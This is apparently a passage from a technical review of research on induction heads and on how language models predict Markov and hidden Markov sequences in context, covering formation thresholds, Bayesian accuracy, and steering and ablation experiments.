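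With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, no heads formed, and Aoyama and colleagues suspected that too few pairs repeat in such short texts. They therefore varied two quantities separately. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and reliability is the share of those repeats that are followed by the same token as before. They generated 64-token sequences from the bigram statistics of web text, imposed a chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence, and trained 60 models. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. With repeats at 10% of positions, heads formed when reliability was 30% or more, but not at 10% or 20%. The reverse combination, with many repeats and low reliability, could fail even when the total number of repeated pairs was the same. The fitted boundary is

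reliability = 0.156 / frequency^0.378.

Natural text lies far below this line. At 64 tokens its frequency is 17%, for which the formula requires a reliability of about 30%, but the measured reliability is 7%. Models trained on natural text with contexts of this length still form induction heads. One likely reason is that reliability varies widely around the average. The pieces of a name repeat very reliably, while the words after "the" hardly do. The boundary is therefore better for judging whether frequency or reliability matters more than for predicting where induction heads will fail to form on real text.

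The last experiment used data generated from synthetic chains over 10,000 tokens. When the next token did not depend on the current one, no heads formed, as measured by this score, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. Near the boundary, only the chain with both word-like categories and a few very common tokens produced heads.

The score is higher when a head attends to a single earlier occurrence. It identifies heads that can copy, but it doesn't measure whether they average over several different successors in the right proportions.

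### Prompting large models with random chains

A direct test is to give a pretrained model a sequence from a random chain, with no instructions, and read off its probabilities for the next token. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, did this with LLaMA models, using digits as states. For ten random chains with four states, the 13-billion-parameter model's error fell steadily as the sequence grew, along a curve similar to that of bigram counting. With nine or more states, the error stopped falling much, including for the 70-billion-parameter model. Bigram counting also needs more data when there are more states, but its error would have kept falling.

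In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on a harder kind of source, the hidden Markov model. Its states follow a Markov chain, but the predictor sees only the tokens that the states emit at random. If the emissions are noisy, the last token doesn't reveal the state, and the best predictor has to use the whole sequence. The tests covered 234 such sources, with up to 64 states and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens.

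The models' accuracy reliably approached that of a predictor with the true parameters when the source had low entropy and mixed quickly. The second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix measures how quickly the effect of a chain's starting state fades. With an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 3% of the initial difference between starting states is left after five steps. With 0.99, 37% is left after a hundred. Slow mixing and high entropy delayed the models' convergence or prevented it, although the predictor with the true parameters was also less accurate in those cases. In a representative case with eight states and eight tokens, Qwen2.5-7B beat n-gram counting at every context length from zero to three tokens. At equal entropy, the number of states made no difference, whereas Liu and colleagues found that it limited older models.

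These models can come close to Bayesian accuracy on average without being exact Bayesian predictors. If tokens are independent draws, their order carries no information, and a Bayesian prediction ignores it. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out that reordering such data can change a pretrained model's prediction. The paper adds that this need not raise the loss much, because the excess loss for one ordering equals the excess loss of the prediction averaged over all orderings plus a nonnegative term, and both can be small.

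*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports a less favourable result on strings generated by short programs. The models' predictions reflected only low-order statistics of the preceding text, and resembled those of a Markov model more than those of a mixture of programs with loops. When the Bayes-optimal reference gave the output less than a 10% chance of ending, the output ended 0.7% of the time, but the models gave ending an average probability of 43%.

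### Which statistics drive the predictions

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined both the outputs and the internals of language models in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, because outputs alone can't identify the method. They first compared 12 open models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 75 hidden Markov sources with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens. No single algorithm matched the models in every case. They then studied Qwen3-1.7B in two settings. In one, the chain mixes quickly and each token nearly reveals the state, so bigram counting is close to optimal. In the other, the chain mixes slowly and the tokens are noisy.

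For each candidate algorithm, the researchers fitted a linear map from the model's internal vector to that algorithm's current estimate. They then changed the vector so that the map returned the estimate for a different sequence, and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match.

Bigram estimates were easy to read from the vectors in both settings, but changing them steered the prediction when the tokens nearly revealed the state and had almost no effect when the tokens were noisy. The estimates that steered the prediction in both settings came from what the paper calls a soft n-gram, a predictor that adds up a learned contribution from each of the last few tokens (four in this test) and is fitted to the sequence so far. With noisy tokens, the model's accuracy matched this predictor's by position 64, while bigram counting still lagged at 4,096. With revealing tokens, all the methods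 reached the optimum by position 1,024.

The test failed in OLMo-2-1B, which predicts these sources poorly. A linear map recovered the ideal estimate of the hidden state well, but even replacing the whole vector did not steer the prediction.

Dai and colleagues changed whole layers' vectors, so they did not test whether induction heads supply these statistics. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested the heads themselves in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, though on a different kind of sequence. They took eight random tokens, fixed four orderings of them, and repeated each ordering eight times, shuffling the order in which the orderings appeared. The correct next token therefore depends on the current ordering, and a bigram average would mix successors from several orderings.

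Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance when the output of all their induction heads was set to zero. The 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, did little damage, so the number of heads removed doesn't by itself explain the loss. Because the next token is certain within each ordering, the experiment shows that these models need induction heads to continue repeated patterns, but not whether they need them to estimate the probabilities of a random chain.

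Induction heads in early layers attended to all successors of the current token, as bigram counting requires, while some in later layers attended mainly to successors from the same ordering. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Saanum and colleagues removed one previous-token head just before one of these later heads. The later head still attended to successors, but it almost completely stopped favoring those from the same ordering. The previous-token head therefore seems to pass on more of the context than a single token, much as the stacked heads of Akyürek and colleagues do.

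The same difference appeared in ordinary sentences. One prompt mentions San Antonio with its Alamo and San Francisco with its bridge, then returns to the Alamo and ends with "San". An early induction head in the 1.5-billion-parameter model attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco", while a later one attended more to "Antonio". The pattern held on average over 32 such prompts.
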